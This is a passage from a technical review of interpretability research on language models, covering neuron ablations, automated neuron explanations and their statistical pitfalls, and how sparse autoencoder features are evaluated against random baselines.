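Recent studies have found similar specialised effects in other kinds of model. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that ablating 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz changed an audio model's genre classifications, while ablating random neurons had no effect. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), ablating neurons identified as syntactic lowered accuracy by about 3% in one condition.

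*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) applies the same idea to SAE features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The right name's lead is its raw score minus the other name's. Ablating a feature reduced this lead by 0.67 on average when the feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. Ablating the top ten features together reduced the average lead from 3.71 to 3.32, and the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time.

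The paper concludes that the features contribute individually but are not collectively necessary. Averaging over prompts may explain part of the small total effect. If the ten features covered ten different names, and each name was the answer in about 6% of prompts, their separate effects would add up to roughly the observed drop. Still, a drop of 0.67 from a lead of 3.71 rarely changes the answer, so other parts of the network must also represent the name.

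*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) measured emotion by how far a model's activations point in an "emotion direction". Zeroing the two to four top-ranked neurons in each layer sharply reduced this measure, and zeroing up to 128 reduced it only slightly more. This suggests that a small group of neurons carries sentiment in the model's internal representation, but the measure doesn't cover the text the model writes.

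Random units are also a weak comparison if most of them do very little. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) adds a comparison with heads from the same layers. Ablating five heads chosen on one part of the data did more damage on held-out data than ablating random or layer-matched heads, but the damage was not reliably specific to the task. A naive ablation method and a corrected one also produced top-five lists with no heads in common.

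Single neurons in large language models may have effects too small to rank. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 250,880 feed-forward neurons. The median effect of ablating one neuron was 0.000024, below the measurement floor of 0.0001, and rankings from two halves of the data correlated at only 0.059. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) also finds that ablating single readable units has negligible effects, and attributes this to redundancy. It recommends ablating the direction the redundant units share.

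SAE features are directions of this kind, and for them too, a clear description doesn't guarantee a consistent effect. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed each feature in many contexts and found that few features changed the output in one consistent way. On present evidence, a unit's selectivity helps predict which outputs it affects, but is a poor guide to how much the whole network depends on it. To find out whether readable units matter more than unreadable ones, researchers would need to compare units from the same layer with similar activation frequencies, and ablate them in groups large enough that other units can't compensate.

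## Language-model neurons: the best-explained few and the rest

An image classifier comes with a list of classes, so researchers can calculate how selective each unit is. Text has no such list, so someone has to read the passages that activate a neuron and describe what they have in common, which is slow work for people. In 2023 a team at OpenAI gave this job to GPT-4, which produced a description and a score for every neuron in a language model. Researchers could then compare the best-described neurons with the rest.

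### Describing every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, worked on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the three steps:

1. Explain. The researchers run tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 sees the excerpts on which a neuron fired most strongly, with the activation on each token, and writes a short description such as "days of the week".
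2. Simulate. GPT-4 receives only the description and some test excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. Score. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

An explanation's score depends heavily on which excerpts are used to test it. Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which uses five excerpts with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. This means half of the test excerpts contain extreme activations, even if the neuron almost never activates that strongly on ordinary text.

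OpenAI announced that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but acknowledged that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. A later count put the number scoring that high at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. Atkinson and Feucht give an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10, and note that scores fall in later layers. Someone who browsed only the top thousand neurons would therefore find the model fairly readable, even though most neurons drawn at random would have bad descriptions.

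OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting, and also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not explain well. Ranking neurons by explanation score favours those with simple behaviour, which are not necessarily the ones researchers want to understand.

The low average also reflects GPT-4's limits. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and scores rose when GPT-4 thought of counterexamples and revised its first attempt. A low score can therefore mean either that the neuron has no short description or that GPT-4 failed to find one.

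The team also searched for units that were easier to explain than neurons. They started from random directions in layer 10, each a weighted combination of neurons, and repeatedly adjusted each direction to raise its explanation score. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. But this compares directions optimised for the score with unselected neurons. A fairer test would compare the directions with the layer's best neurons and score both on fresh text.

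### An audit of the high scorers

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked the descriptions of 300 neurons drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. The sample represents the best-explained neurons well, but not GPT-2 XL as a whole.

For each description they built two sets of sentences. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence, so the researchers could see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron did fire, and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the description. This gave two measures:

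$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fits and fires}}{\text{fits}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{fits and fires}}{\text{fires}}$$

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50, so on average a neuron did not activate on about a third of the sentences that fit its description, and half of the sentences that activated it did not fit. The neuron for "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday. F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's descriptions did contain real information.

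Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the score only suffers if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The description is too broad, like "animals" for the dalmatian detector.

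The researchers also asked how much a description predicts about a group of neurons. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of several neurons in a layer to recognise text that fits a description. They chose the neurons either at random or because GPT-4 had given them similar descriptions.

| Neurons in the probe | F1, random neurons | F1, neurons with similar descriptions |
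|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

A single well-described neuron is much better than a random one, but 16 random neurons are nearly as good as 16 chosen for their descriptions. Donnelly and Roegiest had earlier found the same kind of spread across neurons for sentiment.

In their final test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the neurons had the causal effects their descriptions implied. For a neuron described as responding to years, they would give the model "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value on a sentence about another year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change to match. They found little or no such effect. This is strong evidence against the idea that one neuron controls the concept in its description, but weaker evidence against the descriptions themselves, since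 other neurons may carry the same information.

### Regression to the mean

Picking the top scorers inflates their scores even when the descriptions and the scoring method are sound. A score based on ten excerpts is partly luck, since another ten would have given a somewhat different number. Write a neuron's observed score as

$$X = T + E$$

where $T$ is the average score it would get over many sets of excerpts and $E$ is the luck of this particular set. Over all neurons, $E$ averages zero and is unrelated to $T$. Among the neurons with the highest $X$, though, lucky draws are more common than unlucky ones, because good luck helped some of those neurons get there.

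To see how large the effect is, take the best straight-line prediction of $T$ from $X$. Its slope is the covariance of $T$ and $X$ divided by the variance of $X$. Because $E$ is unrelated to $T$, the covariance is just the variance of $T$, so the slope is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

The line passes through the two averages, and these are equal because $E$ averages zero. This gives

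$$E[\text{true} \mid \text{observed}] = \text{mean} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{observed} - \text{mean})$$

The $E$ on the left means "expected value", not luck. The formula is exact if $T$ and the luck term both follow a bell curve; otherwise it is the best linear approximation. Researchers can estimate the reliability by scoring each neuron twice, on separate excerpts, and correlating the two scores.

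Here is an invented example. The average neuron scores 0.15, the reliability is 0.7 and one neuron scores 0.85. Its expected true score is

$$0.15 + 0.7 \times (0.85 - 0.15) = 0.64$$

A neuron that scores 0.85 would have an expected true score of 0.78 if the reliability were 0.9, and 0.50 if the reliability were 0.5. If the reliability is 0.7 and observed scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, only about 8% of the neurons that score 0.85 have a true score of 0.8 or more.

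A random sample doesn't have this problem, because its lucky and unlucky scores tend to cancel. The right mean also depends on what else is known about the neuron. If the neuron is in a late layer where the average is only 0.05, its expected true score falls from 0.64 to 0.61. The simplest remedy is to choose the neurons using one set of excerpts and report their scores on another.

### Other reasons for the audit's low figures

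The original scores above 0.8 are correlations and the audit's 0.56 is an F1, so the gap between them does not measure regression to the mean. A correlation depends mostly on the strongest activations, while Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. Their test sentences also deliberately covered the whole description. The neuron for "2000" could get a perfect correlation and a precision of 0.5 even if luck played no part. Regression to the mean probably affected the original scores too, but measuring it would require repeating the original test on new text.

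Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the original score, which makes the original score look worthless. Here the problem is restricted range. Every neuron in the audit had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation shrinks when one of the variables hardly varies. If the relationship is linear, with correlation $r$ over all neurons, and the scores in the selected group spread only $u$ times as widely as in the population, the correlation within the group is

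$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With hypothetical values of 0.6 for $r$ and 0.2 for $u$, this gives about 0.15. A score that was quite informative over all 307,200 neurons could therefore look nearly useless among the top 1,700.

Restricted range can't turn a positive correlation into a negative one, though. With 300 neurons, the 95% confidence interval around −0.1 runs from roughly −0.21 to 0.01, so even a weak positive relationship within the top group seems unlikely. A score of 0.95 instead of 0.85 is therefore no reason to trust a description more. Testing whether a description scoring 0.85 is better than one scoring 0.2 would take a sample stratified by score that includes low scorers.

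### Different text, different concept

A neuron's description can change when only the text used to study it changes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early Google language model. The neuron seemed to encode one concept in one dataset and a different concept in another.

For example, if a neuron responds to lists of names, the sentences that activate it most would all be team line-ups in a collection of sports reports and cast lists in a collection of film reviews. A description based on either collection would predict the neuron well on that collection but would be too narrow. Drawing neurons at random doesn't help, because the text is what was sampled too narrowly. OpenAI similarly warned that its own high-scoring descriptions record correlations and could do very poorly on text unlike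 the text they came from.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that interpretability researchers originally hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. Clear descriptions of how neurons behave on familiar text are not enough for that.

### Neurons as parts of circuits

By 2024 much of the field had moved from neurons to SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found these features much more interpretable than neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) trace the move to observations that single neurons fire on many unrelated inputs, that representations seem to change from layer to layer, and that some computations are spread over many neurons.

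*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that part of the case against neurons depended on what earlier researchers had counted as a neuron. Neurons sit in a language model's MLP (feed-forward) layers, which apply a nonlinearity to each neuron separately and then mix the neurons together to produce an output. Earlier comparisons with SAE features had counted the coordinates of that mixed output as neurons. Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, there is reason to expect meaningful quantities to line up with individual neurons, but no such reason for the output coordinates.

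The researchers tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model sees the start of a sentence such as "The athlete that the managers" and has to prefer "like" over "likes". They ranked units by attribution, an estimate from the model's gradients of how much each unit affects this preference. They kept the top $k$, replaced all other units of the same type with their average activations, and measured how much of the preference survived:

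$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, and "nothing" means every unit is set to its average value. A good circuit has few units and a faithfulness close to 1.

Circuits made of true neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until the researchers switched to RelP, a newer attribution method. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness. The earlier conclusion that circuits need far more neurons than SAE features was therefore reversed after the researchers changed both the unit and the ranking method.

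The unit here is one neuron at one token position, so the same neuron at two positions counts twice. The sample is the top-ranked units for one grammatical task, built from four sentence templates with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs each. This supports a claim about how many neurons the task needs, but it doesn't show that neurons in general are readable, since a circuit can be small without anyone understanding its parts. Arora and colleagues give some evidence on readability from a second task, in which the model has to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled specific steps, such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

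In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand-chosen tasks with ten million varied prompts, which they ran through the same Llama model. They took the five neurons with the highest attribution in each layer and looked for groups that repeatedly appeared together. They then tested the groups on another ten million prompts. A group passed on a prompt if ablating it substantially changed the prediction, and if keeping it while ablating nearly all the other neurons in the same layers left the prediction almost unchanged.

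One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers tested the group on 8,000 prompts that end in "an", chosen regardless of whether the group had passed on them. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. Ablating the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. The median was only 0.053 when they ablated all 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four others that are active on most kinds of text. Ablating any one of the six did almost nothing, which fits the redundancy that had made single-neuron ablations so hard to interpret.

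Small groups like this explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of all the test prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. Subject–verb agreement therefore looks like one of the easier cases. The 10.3% may underestimate how often small groups explain a layer's contribution, because the search will have missed some groups. But it is also a lenient measure, since explaining one layer's contribution leaves most of the model's computation unexplained.

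### From under 2% to 90%

Nick Cammarata started the 2023 OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. He says that about 1.7% of neurons in the 2023 project were interpretable by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a recent open model, he estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

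A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In GPT-2, activations barely go below zero, so only the positive pole matters. Modern language models compute each activation by multiplying two values, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs push the model's output in opposite directions. Counting the two poles separately is reasonable, but it changes the result. If 90% of poles have one main function, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then each pole has one main function in only 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would still have two functions, one for each pole.

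How many jobs a neuron seems to have also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from neurons that start with a simple role and grow related ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now believes that a well-known neuron for cats and cars in Inception V1 responds to a V shape found in both.

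He acknowledges that the number depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations one considers. In the small sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures if only strong activations counted. The rise from 1.7% to 90% thus reflects a newer model, a smaller unit, better tools for describing neurons and a test that is easier to pass. Applying the new procedure to GPT-2 XL would show how much of the rise comes from the model.

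*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, studied another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and counted whole neurons. It found that most neurons have a single role, or one role that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. From a neuron's description alone, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so this test has the weakness that Huang and colleagues identified in 2023. A description that is too broad will usually pass, because random text seldom includes passages that fit the description but don't make the neuron fire.

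Tigges and colleagues also ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations on each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and the 92.2% covers only the neurons in those chosen experts. They left intact a "shared" expert that processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) included the shared expert's neurons in the count for the same ablation, which raised the share of active neurons kept from about 7.8% to about 18%.

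The same post reports results for 23 open models at the 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Whether larger models look easier to understand therefore depends on whether researchers measure the share or the number. If a tenth of those 286,000 neurons could not be described, nearly 29,000 neurons would be unexplained on every token.

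This may be why experts disagree so widely about the essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts, one of Huang's co-authors, considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, since researchers could have a fair description of most neurons and still not know how they work together to produce an answer.

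Other recent work still finds neurons with several meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the premise that they are widespread, and splits each neuron's activity into separate groups of meanings before describing it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept consistently respond to others, and that different concepts tend to activate the same neuron at different levels, with little overlap. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations could therefore see one clean concept in a neuron that has several. This is one reason the 90% figure depends so much on the cut-off for weak activations.

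Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this problem by studying what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, which can be positive or negative. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic based on its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

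In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They looked at each neuron's contribution in one context at a time, so they would not have counted a neuron that contributed one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another. The result therefore doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

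Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as practical tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. A Claude agent or a similarity search had picked these neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most, and their effects on the output. The tests therefore show that suitable neurons exist, but not how common they are.

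## Sparse autoencoder features: showcase examples, random samples and random baselines

A few good examples can show that some SAE features are describable. Researchers also want to claim that most features are describable, and that features reflect what a model has learned. Even a random sample of features can't establish the last claim, because a feature can be easy to describe for reasons unrelated to training.

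### Chosen and sampled features in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues closely studied four features, for Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64, and compared each with the output of a simple program that recognises its subject. The Arabic feature's activations correlated with the program's output at 0.74 over 40 million tokens. The best-matching neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature that correlated with the Arabic feature at 0.91. This is strong evidence about these four features, but most features can't be tested this way because no simple program recognises a subject like fantasy games.

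Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, checked whether these examples were typical by scoring a random set of features and neurons as a blinded annotator. To avoid judging units by their strongest activations alone, the team divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum, and drew intervals at random. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. He gave points if he was confident in a description of the unit, if the activating text and the effect on the next token fitted it, and if it was specific, up to a maximum of 14. The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which meant he couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

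A small sample is enough to show a gap that large. The data are less reliable for estimating what share of features is interpretable, because Jermyn scored only about 2.5 intervals per unit, and intervals from the same feature tend to get similar scores. The blinding may also have been imperfect. On random text, features were inactive on 88% of tokens and neurons on only 54%, so an experienced annotator could perhaps have told them apart.

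Two automated tests supported Jermyn's judgment. In the first, Claude wrote an explanation of each unit, and the explanations of features scored much higher than those of neurons. In the second, Claude judged which tokens a unit would make more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%.

All of this applies to the 3,636 features left after the team dropped those that never or almost never fired. How much this exclusion matters depends on the dictionary. In a comment published alongside the paper, Neel Nanda describes replicating the work on another one-layer model. More than half of his features fell into a cluster that very rarely fired. Almost all the features in that cluster responded to the same pattern in the input, which he could not interpret, so the typical feature in his dictionary is uninterpretable if they are counted.

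The dictionary also misses part of what the layer does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. No sample of features from the dictionary can account for the other 21%.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. The largest contained the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which became the best known in the field.

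The bridge feature was one of four that the researchers showed first. They chose features with straightforward interpretations so that an AI judge could score them reliably, and said the four were not meant to represent the dictionary. The judge, Claude 3 Opus, rated roughly 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the descriptions well, and weak ones less well. For example, the bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

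*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside response, praises the work but objects to naming features after their strongest examples. When the bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had argued that the largest activations matter most because they affect the model's behaviour most. The two positions are compatible, because the name fits well when the feature has a large effect but poorly on a typical token where the feature is active. That poor fit matters to anyone who wants to use the feature to detect mentions of the bridge.

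Other features came from targeted searches, such as the search in *Scaling Monosemanticity* for more sophisticated features active on computer code. One feature fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages but not in an English sentence, so it wasn't a spelling detector. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, so it wasn't limited to misspellings in code. When the researchers raised its activation, the model produced an error message for a correct program. Finding a candidate by hand and then looking for cases that contradict its description is a good way to establish that a kind of feature exists.

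The paper also reports safety-related features, including ones for security flaws in code, bias, lying, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues singled these out for their subject matter but warned against reading too much into their existence, because a model can represent lying without lying itself. A model that couldn't represent lying would struggle to follow a detective story, for example.

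If one feature in 10,000 were about deception, a random sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance of including any, so a targeted search made sense. But the search doesn't measure how common these features are or how often the model uses them.

### Random features from Claude 3 Sonnet

To check whether the showcase features were exceptions, the researchers used Claude 3 Opus to calculate explanation scores for 100 random features and 100 random neurons. The features scored significantly higher on average. The researchers also inspected 50 features and 50 neurons by hand and found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

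They separately checked whether the features simply corresponded to individual neurons. They took a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary and calculated each feature's correlation with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of these features, even the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

The precision of a random sample of features depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary. If 80 of 100 random features pass some test, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, whether the dictionary has 4,096 features or 34 million. The published result is limited because it only compares features with neurons. Features can be much easier to interpret than neurons even if many features are hard to interpret.

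Random sampling also depends on which dictionary entries count as features. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it didn't fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Most random draws from the largest dictionary's 34 million entries would therefore be dead, so a random feature from it has to mean one of the roughly 12 million live ones.

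Even those 12 million features left out many concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. For each concept, they gave the model a related prompt, took the five most active features on the last token, and had a person check whether any of the features' descriptions specifically mentioned the concept. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to have a feature. The model may still represent a missing concept through a combination of features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

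Dictionaries of different sizes also divide concepts differently. The smallest had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest eleven. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the same neighbourhood of the smallest. A feature, including a safety-related one, may therefore have no single equivalent in another dictionary trained on the same model.

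### Features from untrained transformers

Even if a random sample shows that most features in a dictionary have accurate descriptions, the SAE may not have found what the model learned. To test whether it has, researchers need to know what score they would get from a model that had learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on several versions of the same models without their learned weights:

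- In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weights in its matrix.
- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input, and the matching weights at the output.
- In a third, they used the original models as they stood before any training.
- As a control, they kept the trained model but gave it fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time.

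They drew 100 random features from each SAE. A language model described each feature, then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were the ones that activate it, a test called fuzzing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The control scored close to chance, so the test does not give everything a high score. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one.

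One possible explanation is that the structure comes from the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few active concepts plus noise:

$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ lists how strongly each concept is present, with most entries close to zero, and the columns of $D$ are the concepts' directions. A layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix $W$ gives

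$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The directions have changed, but $\mathbf{z}$ is the same, so the output is still a sum of the same few concepts. An SAE could find them even though the layer has learned nothing. Real transformers have nonlinearities, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks preserved this kind of structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. They left open which explanation holds for full-size models.

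The features of the trained and randomised models differed in a way that the average score did not reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract, while in the randomised models features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A feature that fires only on the word "nature" is very easy to describe, but even an untrained network can have one.

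Bricken and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2023, when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the result. Their appendix reports a higher median automated score for the random model's features than for the trained model's. Heap and colleagues nevertheless describe the 2023 automated scores as distinguishing well between trained and random models. The trained model did better in Jermyn's scoring by hand and in the test on next tokens, where the randomised features did no better than chance. The appendix attributes the random model's higher median to its having more features that responded to a single token. Among the other features, those from the trained model scored higher.

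Two models can have the same average score even when their features differ. In an invented example, a trained model and a random model both average 0.845. In the trained model, 30% of features respond to a single token and score 0.95, while the other 70% score 0.80. In the random model, 70% respond to a single token and score 0.95, while the other 30% score 0.60.

| | Trained model | Random model |
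|---|---|---|
| Single-token features | 30%, scoring 0.95 | 70%, scoring 0.95 |
| Other features | 70%, scoring 0.80 | 30%, scoring 0.60 |
| Average score | 0.845 | 0.845 |

Two perfectly random samples would give the same average. Reporting the two groups separately would show that the trained model has more of the interesting features and that they are easier to describe.

People who use SAEs can reasonably reply that the automated score depends only on when a feature fires, and that evidence about what a feature does to the output is much harder to get from an untrained model. The Arabic feature made Arabic characters more likely, even though the SAE had no information about the output when it learned that feature. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They also cite earlier work on transformers trained on chess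 games, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They think language may be a special case because its meaningful units, such as unusual words, are already rare in the input.

### Partly random autoencoders

It is also possible to keep the trained model and randomise the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers built three baselines:

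- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, and the encoder learns to use them.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but each may move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).
- The frozen encoder has random firing patterns, and training adjusts only the thresholds for firing and the decoder.

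They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on several standard tests. To test interpretability, they drew 200 random live features from each SAE and asked a language model to describe each one. A second copy of the model used the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the feature. The baselines scored 0.87, and the trained SAEs scored 0.90.

For probing, the researchers picked the single feature that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples. A classifier using only that feature scored 0.69 for the baselines and 0.72 for trained SAEs, where guessing gives 0.50. Each dictionary had 73,728 features, and the highest of that many random scores typically lies more than four standard deviations above the average. Korznikov and colleagues likewise point out that some features in a dictionary this big will line up with a concept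 by chance.

The editing test replaced some of the feature values on a word like "Paris" with values from a word like "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. The baselines scored 0.73 and trained SAEs 0.72. Selection helps here too, because a trained mask chooses which features to swap.

The close results depend heavily on the soft-frozen decoder. The other two baselines lost much more on reconstruction and editing:

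| Version | Variance explained (JumpReLU SAE) | Editing score (BatchTopK SAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

JumpReLU and BatchTopK are two SAE designs that differ in how they keep most features at zero.

Soft-frozen directions aren't very random, because the constraint leaves them plenty of room to learn. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity typically about 0.02 in magnitude. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still go from 0 to 0.6 with any target perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$.

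Another weakness of the interpretability result is that both decoder baselines used a fully trained encoder. The score most directly measures when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. The frozen-encoder baseline did use a random encoder, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, though that is still a lot of describable features for random firing patterns.

The results still undermine the common argument that an SAE which passes the standard tests has found the model's own directions, if an SAE whose directions must stay near a random start can pass them too. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves. They propose the three baselines as a minimum standard, so a new design that clearly beats them all would have better evidence behind it.

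They also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made each activation by adding together about 20 features from a list of 3,200, then gave each SAE a dictionary of 3,200 features. With realistic differences in how often features were active, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features. The other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequently active. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none. So the choice of SAE design can determine whether the dictionary contains the true features, even when the designs reconstruct the activations equally well. The artificial features were active independently of one another, which makes this data simpler than real activations.

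### Scores that depend on the scoring pipeline

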